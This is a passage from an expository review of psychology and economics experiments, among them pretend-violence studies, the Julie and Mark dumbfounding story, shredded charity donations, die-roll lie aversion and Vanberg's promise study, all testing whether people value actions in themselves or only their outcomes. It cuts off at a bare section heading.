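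But not everything that drives people to act is something they want. Mill distinguished desire from will, and thought that people can keep doing something from habit after they stop desiring it, or come to desire it only because they are in the habit of doing it. Sam, for example, stays away from cafés and would pay to avoid one, but he would probably accept if a therapist offered to cure him, so it would be odd to say that he disvalues cafés for their own sake. A woman with the same sort of learned aversion to lying might refuse the cure.

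The woman and Sam may have learned their aversions in the same way, but they differ in what they think of the result. Byrnes believes that people mostly approve of whichever of their desires would impress their friends and idols. If so, reward and punishment shaped their approval too, and counting a stored value as a preference only if the person approves of it wouldn't show that the woman's honesty is independent of outcomes in a way that Sam's fear is not.

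The learning theory suggests another way to tell a lasting preference from a proxy for an outcome that is slow to change. Being told that an action is harmless shouldn't change its stored value much, but doing it repeatedly without harm should. Suppose a woman flinches at telling a harmless lie even after being told it is harmless. If she stops flinching after telling a few dozen, her aversion was a proxy that needed experience to correct it. If she still flinches after years of telling them, and is glad that she does, it would be hard to find anything her preference is still a proxy for, even if she remembers the scoldings that began it.

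## Does the aversion remain when no harm can follow?

Testing whether someone still dislikes lying after telling hundreds of harmless lies would take years. Most experimenters have tried a quicker kind of devaluation test, in which they assure people that an action is harmless and check whether they still dislike it.

### Pretend violence

In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues put 108 volunteers into three groups. One group performed five acts of pretend violence. They hit a research assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand at the end of his sleeve with a rock, fired a metal replica of a handgun into his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. Before each act, an experimenter told them it was pretend and would do no harm, then left the room for a minute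 while they held the weapon and thought about the act. A second group watched someone else perform these acts, and a third made similar but nonviolent movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail into a block of wood or cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife.

The researchers tracked how much the volunteers' blood vessels narrowed, a response that goes with unpleasant stress. They estimated it from blood pressure and the amount of blood the heart was pumping:

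total peripheral resistance = (mean arterial pressure ÷ cardiac output) × 80

| What the volunteers did | Average change from resting level, just before the act | Just after the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed the pretend violence | +75 | +47 |
| Watched it | +34 | +10 |
| Made harmless movements | +29 | −28 |

People who performed the violence responded significantly more than either of the other groups. The gap was already there while people waited for the first act, when the average rise was 90 among those about to perform violence and about 30 in each of the other groups. Readings varied widely, however, and the researchers discarded the measurements of 33 people, mostly because of faulty equipment, mistakes or implausible values.

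The watching group matters because pretend violence can make people imagine a real injury. People can picture a gunshot wound equally well whether they are holding the gun or standing by, so if imagining the wound caused the response, watching should have caused about as much of it as doing. The harmless movements controlled for the physical effort of actions such as swinging a hammer.

However, someone who fires the gun, unlike someone who only watches, would be to blame if it turned out to be real, and she might be nervous about that even if she thought it very unlikely. *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?* (Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman, 2014) describes a follow-up by Dillon and Cushman that compared typical ways of pretending to hurt someone with odd ones, such as pulling the trigger with a string or dropping a hammer on a foot by means of a rope and pulley. People's blood pressure rose more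 when they thought about the typical ways. Someone who feared that the gun was real would have had just as much reason to be nervous about firing it with a string.

The extra reaction to performing the violence appeared in the volunteers' blood vessels but not in their questionnaire answers. Those who had performed it reported no more bad feeling than those who had watched it, though both groups reported more than the people who had hammered nails and cut bread.

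### Flinching and preferring

Only one volunteer declined to perform any of the actions, so the others may have had no preference against pretend violence. Blood vessels also narrow for many reasons besides a dislike of violence. In a separate study, Cushman and colleagues provoked the same response by making people count backwards in sevens. People whose blood vessels narrowed more during this task were somewhat less willing to accept pushing someone off an overloaded lifeboat to save the rest (a correlation of −0.31 among 51 people), but only when they answered on a seven-point scale and not when they answered yes or no. The response therefore seems to reflect a general sensitivity to stress as well as any dislike of violence.

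Obeying the experimenter doesn't rule out a preference against firing the fake gun either, since a weak preference can lose to the wish to avoid an awkward scene. The experiment could have revealed a weak preference in a woman who pulled the trigger if it had let her choose, for the same pay, between firing the gun and misting an imaginary plant, another of the harmless movements.

Even if she picked the plant, her choice might be only weak evidence that she values actions in themselves. Miller and colleagues compare this kind of conflict to being offered fudge in the shape of faeces. A person may know it will taste delicious and still be unable to put it in her mouth. She prefers ordinary fudge because of what she would have to do, rather than because of any result she expects. But she would probably be happy to lose the reaction, as would the man who avoids cafés after a robbery.

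A more basic difficulty is that nobody in the experiment killed or injured anyone, so a person who objected only to killing would have had nothing to object to. The volunteers reacted to movements and sights that usually go with violence, such as firing a replica gun. Stored action values would explain this reaction well, so the experiment is good evidence that such values exist, but it is much weaker evidence for a terminal preference against killing itself. Cushman and colleagues point out that signing a torture order or pressing a button to release a bomb involves none of these movements and may not trigger the aversion.

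### The stage knife and the broken leg

Miller and colleagues investigated whether a dislike of violent movements affects how people judge killing. They asked people how much various things would upset them. Some were violent but harmless actions, such as stabbing a fellow actor in the neck with a retractable stage knife or shooting at a consenting friend behind bulletproof glass. Others involved only witnessing suffering, such as seeing a football player break his leg. Control questions covered ordinary annoyances, such as hearing the birthday song 100 times in a row. Participants also judged how wrong it would be to harm one person to save several others.

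| Experiment | Participants | Correlation between wrongness and dislike of harmless violent actions | Correlation between wrongness and distress at suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upset questions, then dilemmas | 330 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Dilemmas two to three years before the upset questions | 93 | 0.31 | 0.18 (not reliable) |
| Each person answers only one kind of upset question | 73 for each kind | 0.49 | 0.15 (not reliable) |
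| Dilemmas with direct physical harm | 65 | 0.38 | not measured |
| Dilemmas with harm as a side effect and no personal force | 96 | 0.31 | not measured |

Correlations of 0.31 and 0.49 mean that one score accounts for about 10% and 24% of the variation in the other, respectively, so most of the disagreement about dilemmas has some other source. But the correlation held over a gap of more than two years, which is impressive because hardly anyone could have remembered their old answers well enough to match the new ones to them.

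The weak results for distress at suffering may not count against the idea that people refuse to harm out of concern for the victim. Miller and colleagues suggest that someone who hates to see suffering has a reason to spare the man on the footbridge and also a reason to save the five on the track. If the two reasons are about equally strong, her distress won't push her answer either way, however much she cares about all six people.

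In *Not just bad actions*, Reynolds and Conway (2018) tested this explanation in two studies with 558 participants. They repeated the original analysis and got the same pattern. They then used process dissociation, which separately estimates how strongly each person leans towards refusing to do harm and towards getting the best overall result. People who were more distressed by suffering leaned more strongly in both directions, and the two effects cancelled out in their final answers. People with more empathic concern also leaned more strongly towards refusing to do harm. The studies therefore replicated the finding that a dislike of violent acts predicts refusal, but contradicted the suggestion that concern for the victim hardly matters.

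Miller and colleagues avoided the cancelling in their last experiment by having only one victim. A terminally ill man called John asks to die, and another man agrees to kill him. There were 23 possible methods, including pills, a pillow over the face and a shot to the head. One group of participants rated how wrong each method would be, and another rated how much John would suffer. A third group imagined acting out the killings in a film, where nobody could get hurt, and rated how much each would upset them.

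The more people disliked acting out a method, the more wrong others tended to think it was, with a correlation of 0.66. Wrongness was also correlated with expected suffering (0.68). The ratings of dislike and suffering were almost unrelated to each other (0.13), and together they accounted for 79% of the variation in wrongness between methods. These figures are higher than in the earlier experiments partly because they compare averages for 23 methods, and averaging reduces the effect of differences between individuals.

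This result is probably the best evidence in the paper. The people who judged wrongness knew that John would die whichever method Carl used, so they can't have disliked some methods for being more likely to kill him. People also don't seem to have disliked acting out a method because they thought it immoral. If they had, they should also have disliked acting out the methods that cause more suffering, since people judged those more wrong. But outcomes still mattered about as much as actions did, and people might care about outcomes other than John's suffering. For example, they could object to a shot to the head because his family may have to see the body, without placing any value on the act of shooting.

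The researchers also acknowledge that the thought of stabbing may automatically call up a faint idea of the usual injury, and that this idea may be the unpleasant part. The actor with the stage knife would then be reacting to an injury that she knows won't happen. Her reaction would still not be an outcome-based value, if that means a value an action gets from the results she expects. But it would fit the proxy view, in which the mind responds to an action's usual results even when told that this time they will be different.

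The dilemmas without personal force help distinguish a dislike of violent movements from a dislike of harm as a kind of act. Miller and colleagues describe the second attitude as "I don't like doing harm", which they distinguish from disliking harm and therefore avoiding it. Throwing a switch looks nothing like stabbing, so a correlation between answers to the stage-knife questions and these dilemmas would suggest that some people give more weight to actions in general. The correlation was 0.31, but it fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for age, gender, religiosity and answers to the control questions. The evidence that people dislike doing harm in itself, and not just stabbing and shoving, is therefore weak.

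In *Act versus Impact*, Hannikainen, Miller and Cushman looked for political differences in how much people emphasise actions by asking 612 visitors to a website how far they agreed with statements about their own feelings towards actions and about effects on others. Socially conservative people put slightly more emphasis on actions (a correlation of 0.18) and slightly less on outcomes (−0.15). These differences are too small to support the idea that conservatives value actions and liberals value outcomes. People who agreed with statements of one kind also tended to agree with those of the other (0.47), though some may have been inclined to agree with everything. One statement, that an action which truly hurts nobody probably isn't wrong, didn't group with either set. So people can care a lot about outcomes without believing that harmless acts are all right.

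### Julie and Mark

A stage killing involves neither a real killing nor real harm. A cleaner test would keep the act and remove only the harm, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt tried to do in several stories. In the best known, a brother and sister named Julie and Mark decide to have sex while travelling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it secret, and the secret makes them feel closer.

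Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, retell what Haidt and two colleagues reported in 2000. Only 20% of participants thought at first that what the siblings did was OK. The others tended to mention inbreeding or emotional damage, and the interviewer replied that the story ruled these out. By the end, 32% thought it was OK, and many of the rest said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew it was. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and thought a flash of revulsion had produced the verdict. If he was right, people condemned an act after accepting that it had no bad results, as we would expect if they objected to the act itself.

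Royzman and colleagues doubted that people had accepted that no harm would follow. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average). They doubted that the two would never do it again (37), and doubted even more that their relationship would be undamaged (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

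The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, copying Haidt's method with some changes. Of these, 21 disapproved, and all of them continued to disapprove when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. The average number of reasons they gave from a prepared list fell from 2.0 to 0.3, and at some point 15 of them chose the option that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. They looked dumbfounded to an observer, but when the interviewer asked directly, all 21 said they could not believe that there would be no bad consequences. Most of those who had dropped their reasons explained that they had felt pressured to, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

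Of the 21 people who disapproved, 19 could not believe that the relationship would be unharmed, compared with 1 of the 7 who approved. The groups differed less in whether they expected some bad consequence, since 5 of the 7 who approved also did.

In a final study, Royzman and colleagues followed 53 students over a semester to find out how many condemned the siblings' act without having a reason. To qualify, a student had to believe that the siblings had come to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, and ten of them thought that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong. When the researchers interviewed the other four, one changed her verdict, another changed her principle, and a third said he had meant only that society disapproves. The fourth admitted that his answers were inconsistent but kept them, so he was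 the only one of the 53 students who was dumbfounded.

This result is strong evidence against dumbfounding but weaker evidence against the idea that people value actions in themselves. Royzman and colleagues counted people as having a reason if they thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody suffers, and 42% of their sample took this position. That belief does count as a reason for a moral judgment, but anyone who sincerely holds it is a counterexample to the proxy view.

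The researchers asked the students who took this position for a further reason, and 71% of the answers cited general bad consequences, such as what would happen if everyone ignored the norm. They concluded that students who object to acts "all the way down" may be rare. However, someone who values an action in itself has no further reason to give, so asking for one invites her to find a consequence. The answers may describe what the students care about or just the most respectable reasons that came to mind.

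Haidt's original study was never formally published, and the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* treat Royzman and colleagues' work as a failed attempt to replicate it. Haidt and Bjorklund reported that people who had to keep something else in mind ran out of reasons more often but reached the same verdicts. The notes also cite a 2023 study by McHugh and colleagues, which found further evidence that mental load has such an effect. But a distracted person would give fewer reasons whatever her verdict depends on, since people can object to an act because of its consequences and be unable to name them on the spot.

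### Risk and disgust

People might also accept that Julie and Mark came to no harm and still object that they took a risk. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, compare the siblings to a drunk driver who gets home safely. We condemn him because he could have killed someone, even though he didn't. People who care only about outcomes still choose by expected results, so a test that removes harm has to remove the risk of harm too. Haidt's story removes only the actual harm, because the siblings could not have known beforehand how things would turn out.

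In their first experiment, Stanley and colleagues changed the siblings to first cousins and added a story about a woman who cooks and eats a piece of human flesh. People judged an act more wrong when they thought it more likely that the act could have caused harm. The correlation was 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the cannibal.

But their later data support Haidt more than their conclusion suggests. When they also asked about disgust, it predicted how wrong people judged the act to be better than perceived risk did in five of six stories. In the story about the cousins, the correlations with wrongness were 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for risk. Disgust and perceived risk were also correlated with each other, so these results can't show which of them people were responding to.

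To test whether danger affects people's judgments, Stanley and colleagues had 636 people read one of the stories, followed by three ways things could have gone differently. For half of the participants, these were ways the act could have caused harm. On a seven-point scale, thinking about possible harm raised the average wrongness of the cousins' behaviour from 4.57 to 5.04, and of the cannibalism from 6.11 to 6.46. So people do respond to risk, though not by much. The experiment only increased the sense of danger, so we can't tell how much of the 6.11 would remain if people were certain that eating the flesh was safe.

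Uhlmann and Zhu suggest that people may be judging the person more than the act. In their experiments, participants were less likely to run out of reasons when justifying their opinion of someone who did something harmless but offensive than when justifying their condemnation of the act. They could say what the behaviour revealed about the person's character. A defender of the proxy view could welcome this, because someone with a bad character may do harm later even if this act was harmless.

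### Victims that people supply themselves

Kurt Gray, who helped run the pretend-violence experiment, thinks a wrong without a victim is almost a contradiction. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (2012), Gray, Young and Waytz propose that people fit every moral judgement to the same template, in which someone acts deliberately and someone else suffers, and that people perceive a victim even when there isn't an obvious one. In *The myth of harmless wrongs in moral cognition* (2014), Gray, Schein and Ward reported five studies in which supposedly harmless wrongs made people perceive victims, think of harm and see more suffering. They argued that people do this automatically, rather than to justify their judgement afterwards. Schein and Gray add that culture shapes the template, which would help to explain why people disagree about what is wrong.

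If Gray is right, no story can make an act that people find wrong seem harmless to them, because they will imagine a victim without noticing. Haidt's participants would have been objecting to harm all along. But the theory doesn't clearly favour the proxy view. People who think an act wrong because they see a victim are objecting to an outcome, but they may instead see a victim because they already think the act wrong. Miller and colleagues understand the theory in the second way. This is one reason they think it can't explain their own results, since nobody thinks it immoral to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife.

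Critics also complain that the theory is too broad. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) object that it seems to make suffering part of the meaning of morality, so that nothing could offend people morally unless they thought it hurt someone. In a reply on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Haidt, Graham and Ditto accuse Gray of switching between a narrow idea of harm and one that covers damage to groups, institutions and even the spirit. Under the broad idea, it is hard to imagine a harmless wrong. A man who says that incest stains the soul may be predicting a result, in which case he would change his mind about incest if he stopped believing in souls, or he may just be restating that incest is wrong.

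The story of Julie and Mark therefore can't show that people condemn an act even when it does no harm, because most listeners never believed that the harm was gone. The stage and film questions are more convincing because people have often seen actors die on screen and then appear in another film. Some dislike remains in those cases, but it is mainly of movements that look violent.

Incest may still be a good example if we ask about preferences instead of moral verdicts. Miller and colleagues cite Lieberman and Lobel, who found that people's condemnation of incest by others depends on how averse they are to committing it themselves. The students who said that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong presumably did not want to commit incest themselves, and a guarantee that it would never harm anyone would hardly have changed their minds. Most people would refuse even if they did not think it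 immoral. It is less clear whether they would refuse because of the act itself or because of the disgust they would feel during it, and none of these experiments offered people a choice that separated the two.

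## Do people pay to keep to a rule when the outcome is no better?

Economists have run experiments in which people must choose whether to keep to a rule, and keeping to it costs somebody real money. Paying is better evidence of a preference than flinching or disapproving, as long as the person isn't paying for something else, such as a good reputation or a partner's gratitude. Much of the ingenuity in these experiments goes into removing such benefits.

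### A donation that may never happen

*Social preferences or sacred values?* (Chen and Schonger, 2022) describes an experiment in which a decision could be destroyed before it had any effect. Participants in Zurich wrote down how much of 20 Swiss francs (10 in one session) they would give to Doctors Without Borders, and sealed the sheet in an envelope. The experimenters then spun a wheel in front of everyone to determine whether to open the envelope and carry out the decision or shred the envelope unread. If they shredded it, the charity got a fixed amount regardless of the decision, and nobody could find out what the participant had written. Participants knew the odds before they decided.

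Let x stand for everything that results from a decision, including the money a person keeps, the money the charity gets and what others think of her. Let d stand for the decision itself, which here is the number on the sheet. Someone who cares only about results has preferences of the form

u(x)

and someone who also cares about what she decides has preferences of the form

u(x, d)

Usually the two are hard to tell apart, because people who decide to give also see the money arrive. Suppose that Anna and Ben have 10 francs each. Anna cares about her own money and about how much the charity gets from her. Ben cares about his own money and about how much he decided to give:

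Anna: own money + 2√(what the charity gets from her)

Ben: own money + 2√d

If the decision is certain to count, they both give 1 franc. Giving slightly more than d costs 1 per extra franc and adds 1/√d per extra franc to the second term, and the cost and the gain are equal when d = 1.

Now suppose that the decision counts only with probability p. Anna's expected utility is

p × (10 − d + 2√d) + (1 − p) × (a fixed amount)

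Her decision affects only the first bracket. A lower p shrinks the cost and the benefit of giving by the same proportion, so she still gives 1 franc. Ben's expected utility is

p × (10 − d) + 2√d + (a fixed amount)

Giving another franc now costs him only p francs on average, but he gets the full satisfaction of having decided to give it. His best gift is where 1/√d = p, which means

d = 1/p²

Clara, a third participant, puts duty strictly first. She believes she must give at least 3 francs, and once she has done so, she cares only about keeping the rest.

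| Chance that the decision counts | Anna (results only) | Clara (duty first) | Ben (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 in 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 in 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 (all he has) |

Anna doesn't need to follow the formula to give the same amount as the odds change. Suppose she would rather give 1 franc than 4 when her decision is certain to count. If it has only a one in two chance of counting, giving 1 franc gives her a half chance of the result she prefers, while giving 4 gives her a half chance of the one she likes less. If her decision doesn't count, the result is the same either way, so she has no reason to switch. Chen and Schonger prove that this holds for anyone who cares only about results and never swaps a prize for one she likes less at the same odds. The second condition is weaker than maximising expected utility, and even people who give small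 probabilities too much weight can meet it.

The test therefore detects only people like Ben. Clara is stricter about her duty than he is, but her gift is as steady as Anna's. Ben's gift would be steady too if the amount he felt obliged to give happened to match the amount he would give for the results alone.

### What people gave

Participants in Zurich had either a 15 in 16 or a 3 in 16 chance that their decision would count. Those with the high chance gave 25% of their money on average, and those with the low chance gave 38%, which fits a mixture like Ben's. But the experimenters opened only 71 of the 264 participants' envelopes and shredded the rest. The wheel picked the 71 at random, so they are a fair sample, but a small one, and in the main analysis the difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

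Chen and Schonger also ran a larger experiment online, in which 902 people divided 50 cents between themselves and the Red Cross. Average gifts rose from 18% when the decision was certain to count to 27% when it had a 1% chance of counting. They describe the increase as 33% because they compare the change along their fitted trend line, about 7 percentage points over the whole range of probabilities, with the average gift of 23%. The online result is statistically more reliable, but the experimenters could see every decision, including those that didn't count. Probability also explained less than 1% of the variation in gifts, so most of the difference between people's gifts was due to other factors.

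Bone marrow donation shows a similar pattern. Bergstrom and colleagues found that people were less likely to join the donor register if they came from ethnic groups whose members are more likely to be asked to donate. However, people who join can still back out, and others know that they joined, so this case is much less controlled than the sealed envelope.

### Fairness, effort and a cheap good opinion

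Chen and Schonger considered several reasons why someone who cares only about results might still give more when the decision will probably not count. One is a wish to be fair on average. Suppose a man with 10 francs wants the charity to get 3 francs in expectation, and his decision has a 1 in 2 chance of counting. If the charity gets nothing when the experimenters shred his envelope, he has to write down 6. If it gets all 10 francs in that case, it can already expect 5, so he should write down nothing. Someone like him should therefore respond to a lower probability in opposite ways depending on what happens after shredding. Chen and Schonger tried both versions:

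| What the charity got if the envelope was shredded | Average gift, 15 in 16 chance | Average gift, 3 in 16 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 40% |
| The whole sum | 20% | 34% |

Gifts rose in both rows, which counts against this explanation, though there were only about 18 people per cell.

Another possibility is that people don't think hard about a decision that probably won't count, and instead use a generous rule of thumb such as giving half. If so, they should decide faster when the odds are low. In the laboratory, people took about the same time whatever the odds, and those who took longer didn't give less. Online, the researchers could time only the whole session, and people whose decision was certain to count finished faster, the opposite of the predicted pattern. Time is a crude measure of effort, but neither experiment supports this explanation.

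Self-image is much harder to rule out. A participant who writes "16 francs" can think of herself as generous. That costs her 15 francs on average when the decision has a 15 in 16 chance of counting, but only 3 when the chance is 3 in 16. The 2√d in Ben's formula could just as well measure how pleased he is with himself. Chen and Schonger answer that economists usually model self-image as something that depends on comparison with other people or as a long-term investment, and that neither is what Kant meant by duty. This distinguishes self-image from duty, but we still can't tell from the data which of them moved the participants, because both fit u(x, d).

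A gift that will probably never happen is little evidence of generosity, so a participant who is honest with herself shouldn't be very proud of it. This counts against the self-image explanation, which works best if people take credit for the full amount and ignore the odds. They may well do so, but the experiment didn't measure it.

Other people's opinions seem to have the opposite effect. In an experiment by Andreoni and Bernheim, the recipients sat in the same room as the givers, who became more generous as their decisions became more likely to count. Shredding removes concern for others' opinions, which is a good reason to prefer it to experiments where somebody is watching.

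### Lies that pay

In 2005 the economist Uri Gneezy compared lying for money with taking it directly. In one game, a sender knew how much each of two options would pay her and a receiver. She told the receiver, truthfully or not, which option would earn him more, and he then picked one without knowing the payments. In a separate game without messages, other people chose between the same two options directly.

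| Sender's gain | Receiver's loss | Lied to get it | Took it when no lie was necessary | First figure divided by the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% | 55% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% | 40% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% | 58% |

The money at stake is the same within each row, so the gap between lying and taking suggests that many people mind the lie as well as the loss it causes. Gneezy emphasised the differences between rows instead. People lied less when the lie cost the receiver more and lied more when they had more to gain, which suggests that they judge a lie by its consequences.

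Hurkens and Kartik reanalysed these results in 2009 and noted that people also took the money less often when it hurt the receiver more. In every row, roughly half of the people who wanted the selfish result would lie for it. Hurkens and Kartik concluded that Gneezy's data are consistent with just two kinds of people, those who never lie and those who lie whenever they prefer what the lie will get them. On this reading, consequences determine whether a person wants a result, but not whether she will lie to get a result she wants. The samples are too small to establish this, and nobody in the experiment could gain more than $10, so the people who "never lie" might have lied for a larger sum.

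Matthias Sutter found a further problem when he repeated the experiment and asked senders what they expected. Some told the truth because they thought the receiver wouldn't believe it. These senders were trying to deceive, so counting them as honest overstates how much people dislike lying.

A lie that benefits both players is a cleaner test. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2012), in *Why do people tell the truth?*, call a dislike of lying regardless of its consequences "pure lie aversion", and Erat and Gneezy thought they had found it in their die game. But in Vanberg's version, 24 of the truthful senders had expected the receiver to ignore the message. When he asked them why they had told the truth, 19 said they wanted the highest payment and only 5 said that one should always be truthful. In a further experiment, receivers could announce beforehand whether they would follow the message. Every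 sender then sent the message that would earn the most given that announcement, whether or not it was true.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that many people would refuse to tell any lie. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people give honesty some weight of its own, because doubling the payment for both teammates could have outweighed it. Vanberg warns against concluding that only consequences matter. He suggests that people can be committed to a moral rule in general and still make exceptions where it obviously serves no purpose. This is close to the proxy view, but it leaves open what people do when it is unclear whether the rule serves a purpose. *White Lies* also covered lies that cost the liar a little money and help the other person a lot, and some people were willing to tell those too.

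### Being honest and seeming honest

Far more evidence comes from a simpler task, in which a person rolls a die in private, reports the number and gets more money for a higher one. Researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare a group's reports with what honest rolls would produce. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die pays $1 per spot, honest reports earn $3.50 on average and always reporting a six earns $6. People in the studies earned the equivalent of about $4.10.

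The most that a person could gain ranged from a few cents to $50, but higher stakes had almost no effect on how much people exaggerated. People also didn't lie more when they repeated the task.

The money usually came from the experimenters, so honest participants might have been protecting a research budget. But in nearly a dozen of the studies it came from another participant, and people behaved in much the same way. If they were mainly concerned about whoever would lose the money, we would expect its source to matter more.

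They might still have cared about how they looked. In almost all the experiments with a six-sided die, people reported a five, the second-highest number, more often than a fair die would produce it. Someone who doesn't mind lying has no reason to report a five instead of a six, unless a six looks suspicious. Abeler and colleagues therefore ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to separate the wish to be honest from the wish to seem honest.

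In one experiment, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the outcome that paid more. When the researchers raised the share of these winning draws from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied rose by nearly 30 percentage points. A person who minds only the lie itself should behave the same way in both cases, but claiming a win looks more dishonest when wins are rare. Suppose 10 people in 100 really win and 20 of the others lie. Two-thirds of the 30 people who claim a win are then liars. If 60 people really win and 20 others lie, only a quarter of the claims are false.

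In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could check the result afterwards. People exaggerated significantly less, even though the procedure protected their anonymity, which also suggests that they wanted to seem honest. A third experiment shifted people's beliefs about how often others claimed the better outcome by more than 20 percentage points. This made no clear difference to what they reported, so they don't seem to have been copying what they thought was normal.

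A wish to seem honest can't be the whole explanation, though. Many theories in which people care only about money and looking honest predict that everyone will give the same safe-looking report, but that never happens. Only two of the many theories that Abeler and colleagues tested fit the evidence, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest.

This result partly supports each side. Much of what looks like a dislike of lying is concern for an outcome, the opinion of an audience. The rest is an aversion to lying that people feel whether or not anyone suspects them. But Abeler and colleagues acknowledge that this aversion could come from several sources, including moral or religious belief, reluctance to defy the person asking, and self-image.

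### Refusing at a charity's expense

In most of these experiments, people who keep to a rule give up their own money, so it is hard to tell principle from generosity. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, designed games in which keeping to the rule costs a charity money and leaves the decision-maker's own payment unchanged. They first asked 593 people, mostly students, to choose between a €15 donation for children with cancer and €2 for another participant. When nothing else depended on the choice, 93% chose the donation.

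The researchers then made the better result depend on doing something objectionable. In one game, participants could trigger the donation only by lying to another participant, who lost €2 as a result. In another, they could give €15 to the charity directly or pay a €2 bribe to another player, who would then donate €20. The other player ended up with €2 in both cases, so refusing to pay the bribe cost the charity €5 without saving anyone money. In a third, participants had to submit the statement "I support the destruction of the environment" to trigger the donation. They were anonymous, and they knew that the researchers wouldn't use the statement for any other purpose.

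The share of people who refused ranged from 20% in the bribe game to 44% in the statement game. Some refusals were probably mistakes. When the researchers gave 122 other people versions in which the acceptable action also had the better result, between 4% and 12% still picked the other option. Mistakes could explain a good part of the refusals in the bribe game, but not in the statement game, where those who refused gave up €15 for sick children to avoid clicking on a sentence that would have had no effect on the environment.

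Across six such tasks, including a trolley dilemma with real donations, hardly anybody put the rule first in five or more, and only about 10% never did. Choices in one task barely predicted choices in another, although the same people should have refused each time if some cared about actions and others only about results. Generosity was much more consistent, since people who gave more to charity in one game also tended to be more generous in the others.

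Bénabou and colleagues conclude that which principle people follow depends on the context. This is evidence against dividing people into deontologists and consequentialists, but it is less of a problem for the view that people value particular actions. Someone may hate lying and have no strong feelings about bribes, without having a general trait that explains both attitudes. However, the view becomes harder to test if each type of act needs its own weight. Some of these refusals may also have come from passing reactions rather than settled preferences.

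### Whose promise it was

In 2006 Charness and Dufwenberg proposed that people keep promises because they feel guilty if they give others less than those others expect, and a promise raises expectations. On this account, people care about keeping their word only because of what the promise led someone to expect.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to separate the promise from the expectation. In each of eight rounds, 192 students in Jena exchanged short messages in pairs. The computer then gave one player in each pair the power to choose between two options:

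- **Don't Roll:** the chooser gets €14 and the partner gets nothing.
- **Roll:** the chooser gets €10, and the partner has a 5 in 6 chance of €12 and otherwise gets nothing.

Rolling costs the chooser €4 and earns the partner €10 on average. Before they knew who would choose, most players promised to roll. A partner who ended up with nothing couldn't be sure that the chooser had broken the promise, because an unlucky roll could have had the same result.

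After the pairs had exchanged messages, Vanberg gave half of the choosers a new partner from another pair. The choosers knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had exchanged, but the partners didn't know about it. A partner who had received a promise therefore expected as much after a switch as before it. The switched chooser faced someone with the same expectations and the same money at stake, but somebody else had made the promise.

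| The chooser's situation | How strongly the chooser thought the partner expected a roll (0 to 1) | Rolled |
|---|---|---|
| Promised this partner to roll | 0.80 | 73% |
| Promised someone else; new partner had a promise from another player | 0.76 | 54% |
| Promised someone else; new partner had no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

In the first two rows, choosers had nearly the same beliefs about what their partners expected, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yet choosers were 19 percentage points more likely to roll when the promise was their own. In the last two rows, choosers behaved almost the same even though the expectations differed. Vanberg concluded that people value keeping a promise in itself.

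The switch also deals with the objection that generous people make more promises. Everyone in the table had promised somebody, so the rows compare similar people. People may instead have wanted to help a partner because they liked them after chatting. Choosers who stayed with the same partner but hadn't promised anything rolled only 52% of the time, which suggests that chatting alone wasn't enough. There were only 75 such cases, though, and conversations without a promise may have been less friendly.

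Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude. First, both players usually made promises, so people may have been honouring an agreement rather than a one-sided promise, and someone who breaks an agreement wrongs a partner who had promised the same. Second, Vanberg paid participants for their choice in only one of the eight rounds. Chen and Schonger's argument implies that any participants like Ben kept their word more often than they would have if keeping it had certainly cost €4 each time.

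A later experiment, reported by Ederer and Stremitzer in 2017, found that expectations do matter. In their game, a random device could prevent a player from keeping a promise. They varied how reliable the device was, so some partners had less reason than others to expect the promised benefit. Players who could keep their promises did so more often when their partner expected more. Charness and Dufwenberg would predict this result, but a preference for keeping one's word regardless of its effects can't explain it.

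The two findings fit together if people mind disappointing expectations they have raised themselves. Ederer and Stremitzer propose a similar theory, in which a partner's expectations influence what a person does only if she has made him a promise. This makes promise-keeping more sensitive to outcomes than Vanberg thought. But people who keep promises for this reason aren't concerned only with outcomes, because someone who simply wanted to prevent disappointment wouldn't care who had raised the partner's hopes.

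For this reason, Vanberg's partner switch is probably the hardest of these results to explain by outcomes alone. Shredding the decision is a purer test, but it produced only 71 usable decisions in the laboratory. Vanberg observed hundreds of choices and held constant the money at stake, the partner's hopes and the partner's chance of discovering what had happened. The main outcome he couldn't hold constant was what the chooser would think of herself afterwards.

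### Whether self-image is an outcome

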